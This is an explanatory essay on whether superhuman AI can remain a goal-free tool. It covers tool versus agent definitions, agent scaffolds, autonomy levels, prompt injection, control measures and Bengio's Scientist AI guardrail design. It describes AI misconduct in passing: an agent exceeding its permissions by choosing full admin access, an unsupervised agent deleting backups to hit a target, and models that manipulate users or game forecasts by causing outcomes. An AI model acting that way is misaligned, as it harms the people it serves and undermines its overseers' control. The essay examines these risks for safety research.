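# Superhuman AI without goals of its own: whether it would stay a tool, and what harm it could do when misused or misprompted

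## What separates a tool from an agent

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best human experts. It may do nothing else. A chess engine, for example, finds stronger moves than any grandmaster but only displays them. Some researchers have proposed building much more general systems that work the same way. These would answer questions about medicine, engineering or strategy better than any person could, and leave people to decide what to do with the answers. Such a system is usually called tool AI. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal.

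The distinction between tools and agents matters because the best-known fears about advanced AI concern agents. A system with a goal may have reasons to deceive the people in charge of it or to resist a shutdown, and the argument is that a system without one would have no such reasons. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could build a superhuman system without goals and keep it that way, and about how much harm it could do simply by obeying. They also use the words "tool" and "agent" in incompatible ways, which has made the disagreement harder to follow.

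### Reporting an action and carrying it out

The contrast between tools and agents dates from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the forum LessWrong. The critique explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of AI smarter than people. A LessWrong entry credits Karnofsky with coining the term "tool AI".

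In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a person by describing A, its probable intermediate outcomes, and other actions that also score well on P.

Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another, or ignore the screen. The program scores the routes but not the act of displaying one, so nothing in the calculation favours a misleading display. Some software can run as either a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but the same program can list its top candidate answers with a score beside each and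 leave the speaking to someone else. Karnofsky expected tools by default partly because a program can easily stop after working out an answer, without acting on it.

The idea also exists as a few lines of pseudocode by Karnofsky, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), quotes and criticises. The program goes through every possible action a, predicts the outcome f(a, D) from the data, scores that outcome with a function U built from the user's request, and keeps the action with the highest score:

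a* = argmax U(f(a, D))

The last line of the program reports a*. Swap "report" for "execute" and the tool is an agent.

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute under criticism, objected that the sketch leaves four things unexplained: how the program works out what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds a good plan without checking every possible one, and how it explains the plan to the user. The last bears most directly on the distinction between tool and agent. To explain a complicated plan well, a program has to model the user and choose the explanation that will leave them with accurate beliefs. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) added that a user who cannot follow the plan depends entirely on the summary. Google Maps avoids this problem because a route is easy to draw. A program that chose its words for their effect on the user would already be doing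 some of what an agent does, even if its only output were text on a screen.

A tool is not quite the same as an oracle, which is a system confined to answering questions. Confinement limits a system's output but doesn't determine what goes on inside it. Karnofsky, whose proposed tool had no goal of its own, complained that writers on oracles usually imagined an agent with its own goal that humans were trying to keep locked in a box.

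### Ability, agency and autonomy

Much of the confusion about tools and agents comes from treating ability, agency and autonomy as one property. Ability is how well a system does a task. Agency is how much it selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. Autonomy is how much its deployer lets it do without a person's approval.

Current definitions of "agent" mix agency, ability and autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that computer scientists have used the word since the 1970s without agreeing on its meaning, and compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's agents are "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's are systems in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of software. A programming assistant that plans all its own work but stops for permission before every command fits Anthropic's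 definition but does not clearly fit OpenAI's. The paper treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree along five dimensions, one of which is autonomy. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, also treats agenticness as a matter of degree and includes "independent execution" among its components, but distinguishes agenticness from how well a system performs. Including autonomy is reasonable for grading products but unhelpful for asking whether a tool would stay a tool, because an owner can change a system's autonomy in a second with a menu setting, without changing its ability or agency.

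Real systems occupy quite different combinations:

- Rybka, a chess engine on Karnofsky's list of tools, plays far better than any human. When it displays its analysis it has almost no agency, since it scores positions on a board and not the effects of showing them to anyone, and it has no autonomy at all. It is superhuman without acting.
- The stability control in a car has a single narrow ability and a great deal of autonomy. As Yudkowsky pointed out, it does not put up a suggestion and wait for the driver. High-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds on the same terms.
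- Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is highly able and selects its commands for what they will do to a user's files. In its manual setting it has little autonomy, because it halts for approval before most actions.
- The same Claude Code with its permission checks switched off has the same ability and the same agency, and nearly complete autonomy.

### How a scaffold makes an agent out of a model

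Without tools, a language model "can only respond with text", according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. (Tools here are functions that a program can run, such as reading a file or searching the web, not tools in Karnofsky's sense.) The model's text takes effect through a scaffold, ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory and ways to act. Many engineers call the scaffold a harness, and Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses both words.

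*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, step by step.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains the user's request, some standing instructions, a list of the functions available, and a note on which folders the agent may write to.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns text. The text is either a message for the user or a "tool call", a structured line that names a function and its inputs, for example a command to list the files in a folder.
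3. If the text is a call, the scaffold runs it on the user's computer and adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt to the model, and the process repeats from step 2. It ends when the model returns a message with no call in it.

One request from a user can set off hundreds of calls. The scaffold provides memory by giving the model saved text. Codex keeps its requests stateless, meaning the server doesn't need to keep anything from the previous request, so the scaffold resends the entire history each time. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. Claude Code carries information between sessions by saving notes to a file and loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file when a new session starts.

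None of these steps alters the model. Someone could run the same loop by hand in a chat window: read the command the model suggests, type it into a terminal and paste the result back into the conversation. The scaffold automates the typing and pasting, which removes the point at which a person might have decided against the command. Bolin notes that Codex can send its prompts to any server that follows the same interface, so the model can be replaced.

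Training matters somewhat, because developers train current models to produce well-formed calls, and a model without that training would do badly in the loop. But even a trained model only produces text until somebody connects it to software that acts on that text. A command to delete a folder, for example, is only advice until the software runs it. So nobody can tell from a model alone whether it will serve as a tool or as the core of an agent.

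### Five levels of autonomy

A scaffold's designer has to decide how much the scaffold may do alone. Engineers have used graded scales of autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and compares it with the levels the car industry uses for automated driving.

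The framework adopts a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on ability, Feng and colleagues keep the model, functions, computer and request the same at every level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

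| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search queries and summarises reports while the user does the research | Runs the whole job; the agent acts only on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, and checks with the user on which literature to pursue | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
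| 4 | Approver | Does the research, and stops only for things like a login or a final yes to the report's format | Supplies what is missing; approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts | Reads the activity log; can shut the agent off |

Feng and colleagues give Microsoft Copilot as an example of level 1 and place OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, at level 2. All five levels describe agents. Karnofsky's tool would fall below level 1, since even a level 1 agent may act when the user tells it to.

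They too separate agency from autonomy, but they define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so an agent gains agency as it gains functions. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is a program that can only call a calculator but does so all day without supervision. Agency in this sense is different from selecting outputs for their effects. A trading program that can only place orders may still choose every order entirely for its effects.

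The scheme still depends on ability in places. Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's level by running it first with no help, then with increasing help from a user until it passes a set of tasks. An agent that passes unaided counts as level 5. This procedure seems to measure the highest level an agent is able to work at, which may be well above the level at which a cautious company would run it. They also allow that level 5 can be justified where the material is so complex that it "evades user comprehension" and a person's contributions would only introduce errors. That condition might often hold for a superhuman system, and the system's ability would then be a reason to remove the person.

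### Misuse, misprompting and prompt injection

A system with no goals of its own can still do damage because of what a user or an outsider does. In misuse, the system works as intended and the user wants to do harm. In misprompting, the user means well but gives an instruction that doesn't say what they want or leaves out an important limit. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them instead of the user's.

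Shavit and colleagues similarly distinguish abuses, failures and vulnerabilities. Abuse is misuse, and prompt injection is one kind of vulnerability. "Failure" is broader than misprompting because it also covers a system that botches a clear instruction. In practice, misprompting and botched instructions can be hard to tell apart. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. This is misprompting, because the user set no spending limit and did not say to shop locally, but hardly anyone would have thought to say either, and a better system would not have needed to be told.

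Misuse and misprompting also need different remedies. Checking who the user is and what they intend may help against misuse, but not when a trustworthy employee leaves out half a sentence. Clearer instructions help with that mistake, but they do not stop an attacker who has planted a line of text in a log file.

### One request at three settings

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on rented servers, databases and storage, and a manager types "cut our cloud computing bill by 30%" into an AI system. The model and scaffold stay the same, but the system's autonomy varies across three settings: it only recommends changes, it acts after a human approves, or it acts alone within set bounds. These settings correspond to levels in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

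**Advice only.** The system reads the bills and usage records and returns a list of possible savings: $9,000 from switching off idle test servers, $8,000 from shrinking oversized databases, $6,000 from a one-year commitment to the provider, and $7,000 from deleting backups that nobody has opened for two years. Together these would save exactly 30%. An engineer reads the list, remembers that the auditors need those backups, and crosses out the last item. The company saves 23%, and correcting the mistake takes the engineer a minute.

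Claude Code has a setting much like this, called plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent explores and writes a proposal but does not edit the user's source files until the user approves. It does run some commands to explore, so even giving advice involves a little action. Karnofsky anticipated this when he described a tool as taking its data as given, perhaps with a short list of safe queries for collecting more, and otherwise recommending that someone collect it.

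**Approval of each step.** Now the scaffold can change things, but it shows the engineer each command and waits for approval before running it. The engineer approves the shutdown of one test server, then another, then a few dozen more. Among these routine requests is a command to delete a storage volume with a long identification number. It is the same item the engineer crossed off the list a moment ago, but now it appears on its own, and nothing on the screen mentions auditors. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. This setting doesn't quite fit their scale, because the agent does all the planning, as at level 4, but executes nothing without consent, which they describe as a feature of level 1.

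A company can also replace the engineer with a guardrail, a separate check that estimates the harm of a proposed action and can block it. In Claude Code's auto mode, now usually the default for interactive use, a second model performs this check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case similar to the manager's request, in which an employee wanted read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the guardrail blocked the action.

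**With no supervision**, the loop runs until the projected bill has fallen by 30%. The backups count towards the target and nothing in the request says to keep them, so the system deletes them, regardless of the loss. Nobody has attacked or misused the system, and it has followed its instruction exactly. Claude Code lets users undo file edits by saving a copy of each file first, but Anthropic warns that it cannot do this for databases, deployments and other remote systems, which are what the company is paying for.

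## The view that superhuman systems can stay tools

Writers who think superhuman AI can stay a tool mean different things by "tool". Karnofsky meant a system that reports and never acts. Others accept systems that act, as long as each has a small job or people and organisations stay in charge. Still others doubt that AI will stay a tool by itself and want governments to require it.

In her 2025 talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner urged sceptics to take seriously the idea that AI can stay a tool before arguing with it. Almost every AI system in use at the time worked as a tool. For example, a person opened ChatGPT, typed a question, read the answer and closed the app. If AI keeps working like that, the main concern is who uses it and for what, and nobody needs to worry much about the system's own goals.

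### Reporting as the default

Karnofsky wrote that nearly all software in 2012 could run as a tool and usually did, and that programs kept overtaking people in new fields while remaining tools. Karnofsky also guessed, without much confidence, that any intelligent program would score possible actions and carry one out in separate steps, so that even a general AI could report its scores without acting. Karnofsky argued that such a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI.

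The safety benefit comes from the user's chance to inspect the plan before anything happens. Karnofsky thought this would help even people who eventually wanted an agent, because they could ask the tool what a proposed goal would lead to before giving that goal to an agent.

Karnofsky had already heard several objections. One was that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that engineers could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. Another objection was that some team would build an agent to gain power before its rivals did. Karnofsky did not rule this out, but he argued that people greedy enough to release a powerful program before testing it would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals, so the world would need security measures against them more than it needed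 the theory.

The weakest step in this argument is assuming that owners will keep software as a tool because it can work as one. Google Maps left the steering to the driver partly because it had no way to steer. A self-driving car does the same kind of route calculation and then follows the route. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a LessWrong discussion eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, one reader credited him with anticipating the boom in generative AI. But the reader thought the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had argued that agents would be more capable and more valuable than tools, was winning in the end, because companies were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could.

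Karnofsky's guess about separate steps was half right. Engineers can still leave out execution by not giving a language model a scaffold. But the model doesn't hold a list of scored candidate actions like the one Watson could display. Toner describes such systems as grown rather than built, because a mathematical process adjusts billions of numbers until the result seems to work, and nobody understands it component by component. If a user asks the model for its reasons, it generates more text, which may not match the calculation. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* had already treated explanation as a separate problem. Users of a modern model can therefore still pause before acting, but they have much less to examine when they do.

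### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler dropped the requirement that a system never act. The report starts from the premise that people want AI to get tasks done. A "service", in Drexler's sense, does a bounded task with bounded resources. Engineers can automate human work piece by piece, including AI research, so the services would eventually include one that develops new services. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could do, without any one system needing both general abilities and long-range goals.

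Drexler's model case is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, because texts are about those things. But its task is to turn one piece of text into another, and the task ends there. If developers optimise it for quality and economy, any computation it uses for something else lowers its score. Drexler therefore regards strong optimisation as a constraint on a system, whereas many other writers had regarded it as the source of danger. The same reasoning applies to instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, which help in achieving almost any other goal. They are of little use to a system whose task ends when it has translated a paragraph, compared with one whose goal extends indefinitely into the future.

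Advice is a harder case, because a superhuman adviser could do a great deal through its client. Drexler's answer turns on what the developers optimise. Let U be how well things turn out. If they optimise the adviser for results, it will choose the message m with the highest value of

E(U | the client hears m)

where E stands for the expected value. A message that frightens the client into obeying may then score well. Developers could instead have the adviser rate each option a by

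E(U | the client does a)

The calculation no longer includes the chance that the client will accept the option, so the adviser gains nothing from manipulative wording. Such an adviser can return several options with the costs, benefits and risks of each. Drexler adds that competition may still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

Drexler also doubts that leaders would hand their largest decisions to AI. Machines will control missiles and financial trades, where a fraction of a second matters, but strategy is made more slowly. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for very fast responses. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options," Drexler writes, and a person in a hurry can pick one from the list.

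It is doubtful whether many bounded services can match one unified system. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. For example, a program might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as a lawyer does. But he objected that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent.

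Writing the comments was itself an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations and reading, and kept revising it while writing. It is hard to see how a service that understands ideas would pass such an impression to a service that writes essays. Ngo accepted the use of modules, but thought that requiring people to specify what each one does and how it connects to the others would hurt performance, because networks that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming designs with human-made parts. Somebody or something also has to coordinate the services. A coordinating service that could take on any new task would need broad knowledge and the ability to follow plans over long periods, the traits Drexler wanted to keep out of any single system.

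On strategy, Ngo and Drexler disagree about what leaders will be free to do. Ngo imagines a chief executive who cannot improve on the strategy one AI suggests or on the way another carries it out. A company has no reason to keep paying such a person, and the combined system that remains might be given a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Drexler's report allows for this scenario, since it predicts that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless more powerful people, such as a board of directors, remove them.

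In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, safety researcher Rohin Shah identified Drexler's method, rather than any particular design, as the core idea. The method is to look at the path by which AI is developing, without assuming that it ends in one superintelligent agent. In the discussion that followed, Shah doubted that separate services would perform as well as a system trained as a whole. He also wondered whether trial-and-error training in a very complex environment might produce a long-term planner, a possibility that Drexler had not addressed enough.

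Shah defended services with an example in which one service thinks for an hour and writes a plan for a long task, and another reads the plan and carries out the next step. Each is bounded, but together they could pursue something for years. Shah first said that this pair would have no instrumental goals, then withdrew the claim when pressed. The plan might call for gathering resources or deceiving people who would interfere, even though neither service had those aims. Shah still thought this version was easier to deal with, without being able to fully explain why. One advantage is that a person can read the plan before the second service acts on it, though an owner in a hurry could remove that check.

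Drexler concedes much of this in the report. Superhuman services would make general agents easier to build, and someone will probably build them "unless actively prevented". No sharp line separates a safe service from an unsafe agent. Four years later, after the arrival of large language models, Drexler conceded more. The report had described specialised systems for specialised jobs, and had argued that combining everything in one agent would only add complexity. But a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler thought this weakened the argument considerably, though not decisively, since developers were still adapting the general models to particular jobs.

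### A large predictor and a thin layer

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, defends a narrower claim about where an agent's intelligence comes from. Barak does not deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and does not argue that a human must always be in the loop.

A language model gets its basic training by predicting the next fragment of text in a huge, fixed collection. Its guesses during this stage don't affect what it reads next, and it isn't rewarded for influencing anyone. Barak argues that it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence. If so, even agents will get most of their intelligence from very large static predictors, and the part that makes them act can be small. Barak calls the predictor in GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, an "intelligence forklift" and says that 99.9% of the computation went into building it,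 with a light "adapter" added to make it a useful chatbot. At that ratio, a training run of 10^25 arithmetical operations would leave 10^22 for the adapter.

On this view, tools and agents are specialists, so Gwern's question of which will displace the other matters less than it seems. Drexler's later reflections give Barak some support. Language models gained broad knowledge of the world with little or no acting in it. This reassured Drexler, who had expected that systems might need long trial-and-error training in realistic environments to learn as much.

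But a part that does little of a system's computation can have much of the control, just as a forklift's driver decides what gets lifted while the machine does nearly all the lifting. Any layer put on top of a static predictor could use its superhuman knowledge, including a layer with a harmful goal. That layer can be simpler than Barak's adapter, even just a prompt. Drexler observed that, given the right prompt, a model without goals can play the part of a system that has them, and that a system playing such a part has in effect become one.

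The 99.9% figure also applies only to a particular generation of models. Aguirre (2025) noted in *Keep the Future Human* that the major advance since mid-2024 had been in reasoning models, which rely on more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which outputs that earn reward become more likely) and on more computation when they are used. If developers keep shifting effort in that direction, the added training will no longer be a thin layer on top of the predictor. Experiments are needed to determine how much ability this training creates and how much it only brings out of the predictor.

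### Control by people and organisations

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People fear that rising capability will give AI systems more and more power, until humans lose control. Many safety researchers assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they try to make sure those systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that power.

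Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere over having a person approve every action. Approval on that scale gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the approver starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses to a less careful competitor. Auditors can instead test a system before anyone deploys it. Monitoring software can call in a person when the system behaves in ways the operators didn't expect, and a circuit breaker can halt everything at a preset threshold. Two more of their methods would have saved the backups in the cloud-bill example without an engineer reading each command. Under the security rule of "least privilege", the company would have given the agent an account that could switch off idle servers but could not delete storage. Under a rule that actions must be reversible, the deletion would have taken effect only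 after, say, thirty days.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more people to do this sort of work for a living. They compare the change to the Industrial Revolution. Before it, most jobs involved manual labour, whereas people in factories today monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Similarly, a growing share of human work would be telling AI systems what to do, which is harder than it sounds, and checking that they do it.

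There should be time to build these controls, because companies and hospitals adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. After enough failures like this, buyers become cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will stay in control mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They point to self-driving cars, where the careful company, Waymo, did better than its rivals. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax,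 had to sell its self-driving unit.

A few car companies are weak evidence, and car crashes are unusually easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries, such as meatpacking, mining and steamboats, in which companies competed by cutting safety until regulators stopped them, and they want AI regulated for the same reason. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they concede that a company could be so large that its bankruptcy after an accident would be little comfort.

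The larger difficulty is Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They admit that chess is an exception, since a human player who teams up with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed and expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess. If many tasks do, people with AI will be following the AI's advice, and nobody will be able to do some of the jobs in specifying and checking well. Limits on permissions would still work, since a locked account stays locked however clever the program using it is, but people's judgement about when to unlock it would be much less reliable. The case is therefore a good deal weaker for superhuman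 systems than for systems that people can still keep up with.

### Staying with tools by law

Toner sees strong commercial reasons to build very general systems that take a broad instruction and work on it for a long time without much review, and expects companies to build them unless this proves technically impossible or someone intervenes. Aguirre agrees that companies are heading this way and proposes an intervention.

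Aguirre, a physicist, would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the best human experts, at least until somebody can guarantee control over them. "Autonomy" here covers both the ability and the permission to plan and act independently. A system with only one of the three properties is fairly easy to manage. Examples are an auction bot, which acts alone but can do little else, and AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go. A system with two is more useful but needs more care, such as an oracle that has superhuman knowledge of every subject but takes no action of its own. Everything short of Aguirre's limit could count as "Tool AI", a much broader use of the term than Karnofsky's because it includes narrow agents such as self-driving cars.

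Aguirre thinks people would give up little by waiting to build more powerful systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at its task and used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Engineers could also combine narrow parts into a broad system, as Drexler suggested, and people could follow what passes between the parts. Some cures would take longer to arrive, which Aguirre considers a real loss. But people could still build the more powerful systems later, and a decision to build them too early might be irreversible.

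The proposal relies first on liability. Developers of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Ordinary fault-based rules would apply to developers who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they had adequate guarantees of control. Aguirre wants a guarantee to consist of the probability of a given failure and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the program down.

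Limits on computation would back this up. Aguirre suggests capping the total computation that goes into any model's output at 10^27 operations, and the speed at which it runs at 10^20 operations per second. Reporting would be compulsory from a hundredth of those levels. Governments could enforce the limits because very few companies make the necessary chips, and the chips can be built with locks. A lock could prevent a chip from connecting to any chip outside an approved group, or disable it when its licence ran out. Regulators could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than about 150 kilometres away.

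The proposal requires at least the United States and China to decide separately that they do not want superintelligence. Aguirre hopes they will see that superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it. The limits would also become less effective as systems need less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 10^25 in five years, where the proposal requires only a report.

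The exemption for passive systems may be even harder to maintain. Aguirre admits in a footnote that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Aguirre suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the tool less useful. The manager who wanted a smaller cloud bill was asking what to do, so such an oracle would have had to decline. If an oracle did answer, adding a scaffold would be enough to make it act on its own advice, so a law that exempted the oracle would also have to cover everyone able to write the scaffold.

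## The view that a system must be built so that it wants nothing

A language model without a scaffold cannot act, but it may still choose its words for their effect on the reader. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, thinks current training encourages this, because models first learn to imitate people and then to earn their approval. He calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Using such a model only as a tool would not remove the danger, because its advice could already serve some other goal. Bengio would rather build a system that never acquires goals, and put whatever goals a larger system needs into ordinary code that people can read.

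Bengio calls the proposal Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a world model that generates theories to explain data, joined to an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The paper foresees three uses: helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build still smarter systems more safely. It also claims that Scientist AI would become safer with more computation, because its training has a single correct solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it.

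The 2025 paper made this case without equations. In June 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They specified the central component and tried to show that training is very unlikely to make it dangerous.

### Recording who said what

An ordinary language model learns to continue the text it reads, including text in which people lie, flatter or plead for their lives. Scientist AI would learn from the same sources, but only after every record had been relabelled as either a factual observation or a "communication act", a step Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualisation. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records who said what, where and when.

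For example, the Flat Earth Society states on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The relabelled record is only that the society made this statement in 2025, which is true. The system can still give the claim itself a probability close to zero. Even text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", can become a true record, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" The system then has to explain why people write what they write. It treats a threat in a novel as evidence about novelists, and it is not trained to produce more threats.

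Most human writing consists of communication acts, so a system trained on it might learn a great deal about what people say and little about what is true. The design therefore requires the system to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever someone has claimed X. If hundreds of doctors in different countries report that a drug works, one fact about the drug explains all the reports, whereas explaining them by the doctors' motives requires a separate account for each doctor. This is why Bengio and colleagues expect the system to settle on the shared fact. They treat this as an assumption to test, perhaps by asking a trained system the same question in several paraphrases and translations and checking whether the answers agree.

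### Estimating what the evidence supports

The core of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the answer is 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for which word comes next.

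The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves once all the evidence has been taken into account. The calculation begins with a prior, a probability for each possible theory before seeing the data. It then raises the probability of theories that made the data likely and lowers the others. In symbols, P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is a fixed collection of n records, and the posterior is

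Pₙ( · ) = P₀( · | Dₙ)

The prior covers theories of how one thing causes another, and it favours those with short descriptions.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. Suppose the system initially gives the product a 70% chance of being safe, and that companies call their products safe 99% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false. The statement then raises the estimate only to 72%. If an independent laboratory passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, and it passes this one, the estimate rises to 96%. A system that recorded the company's statement as a fact would already have been at 100% before the laboratory's test.

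Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over every statement in human language, so the Predictor only approximates it. It can answer directly, which is quick but may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions, or it can use a second trained component, the Explainer, which generates relevant intermediate statements. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor gives each step a probability, repeats this for several sketches and averages the results. The system can then show the steps along with its answer.

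Bengio and colleagues call such a system honest, in the limited sense that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the kinds of theory it can represent, not on the effects the answers would have. An honest system can still be wrong. If the data contain nothing about a new hazard, the system may assign high probability to an answer that overlooks it.

### Training without reward for consequences

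The Predictor's training must never reward it for what its answers cause. Developers therefore cannot use reinforcement learning that scores answers by later events or by users' approval. They also cannot save several versions of the Predictor, release them all, and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best, because a forecaster can improve its record by changing events as well as by predicting them better. In LawZero's example, a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup predicts that Brazil will lose, and then loses on purpose.

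To prevent this, developers finalise the data before training starts. Training penalises the Predictor when the probability it gives a future event differs from the posterior probability, but never for causing the event or failing to cause it. Drexler had proposed a similar idea for advisers. Bengio and colleagues extend it to the entire training process and call this consequence-invariance.

The Predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Records of what happened after its release may also enter the data for a later training run, so one version's answers can influence what the next version learns. Bengio and colleagues argue that the current version gains nothing from influencing its successor's data, because its own training data are already fixed.

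### The guardrail and the scaffold

LawZero says the training yields "neither sycophant nor schemer", but a system without goals also has no goal of preventing harm. If asked whether a certain procedure would make a deadly toxin, the Predictor would simply estimate the probability. The design therefore adds a guardrail, which uses the Predictor's own forecasts to decide whether to release its answers.

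In LawZero's example, the Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working. Before releasing this number, the system asks the Predictor two more questions: how likely is some harm H, which the designers have specified, if the user receives the answer, and how likely is it if the user receives nothing? The guardrail compares the two on a log-odds scale:

rise = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

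Q is the Predictor's estimate. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more, the user sees only the word "noprediction". LawZero supposes a 30% chance of harm from releasing the answer. If withholding it would leave a 1% chance, release multiplies the odds of harm by about 42, a log-odds rise of 3.7, which any sensible threshold would block. Using log-odds also gives weight to rare disasters. An answer that raised the chance of a pandemic from one in a million to one in 100,000 would add very little absolute risk but multiply the odds by ten.

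The same check can apply to actions. Lu and Bengio imagine an agent trying to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service, and create a new vulnerability. Written thresholds then determine whether the installation goes ahead.

The agent in this example belongs to the scaffold, which also decides what to do with the Predictor's answers. Developers must write down every criterion the scaffold uses to choose among outputs, and auditors must be able to check it. The complete system does have agency, because the guardrail's purpose is to select outputs for their effects. Bengio and colleagues claim only that the Predictor has no agency and that people can see where the system's agency is.

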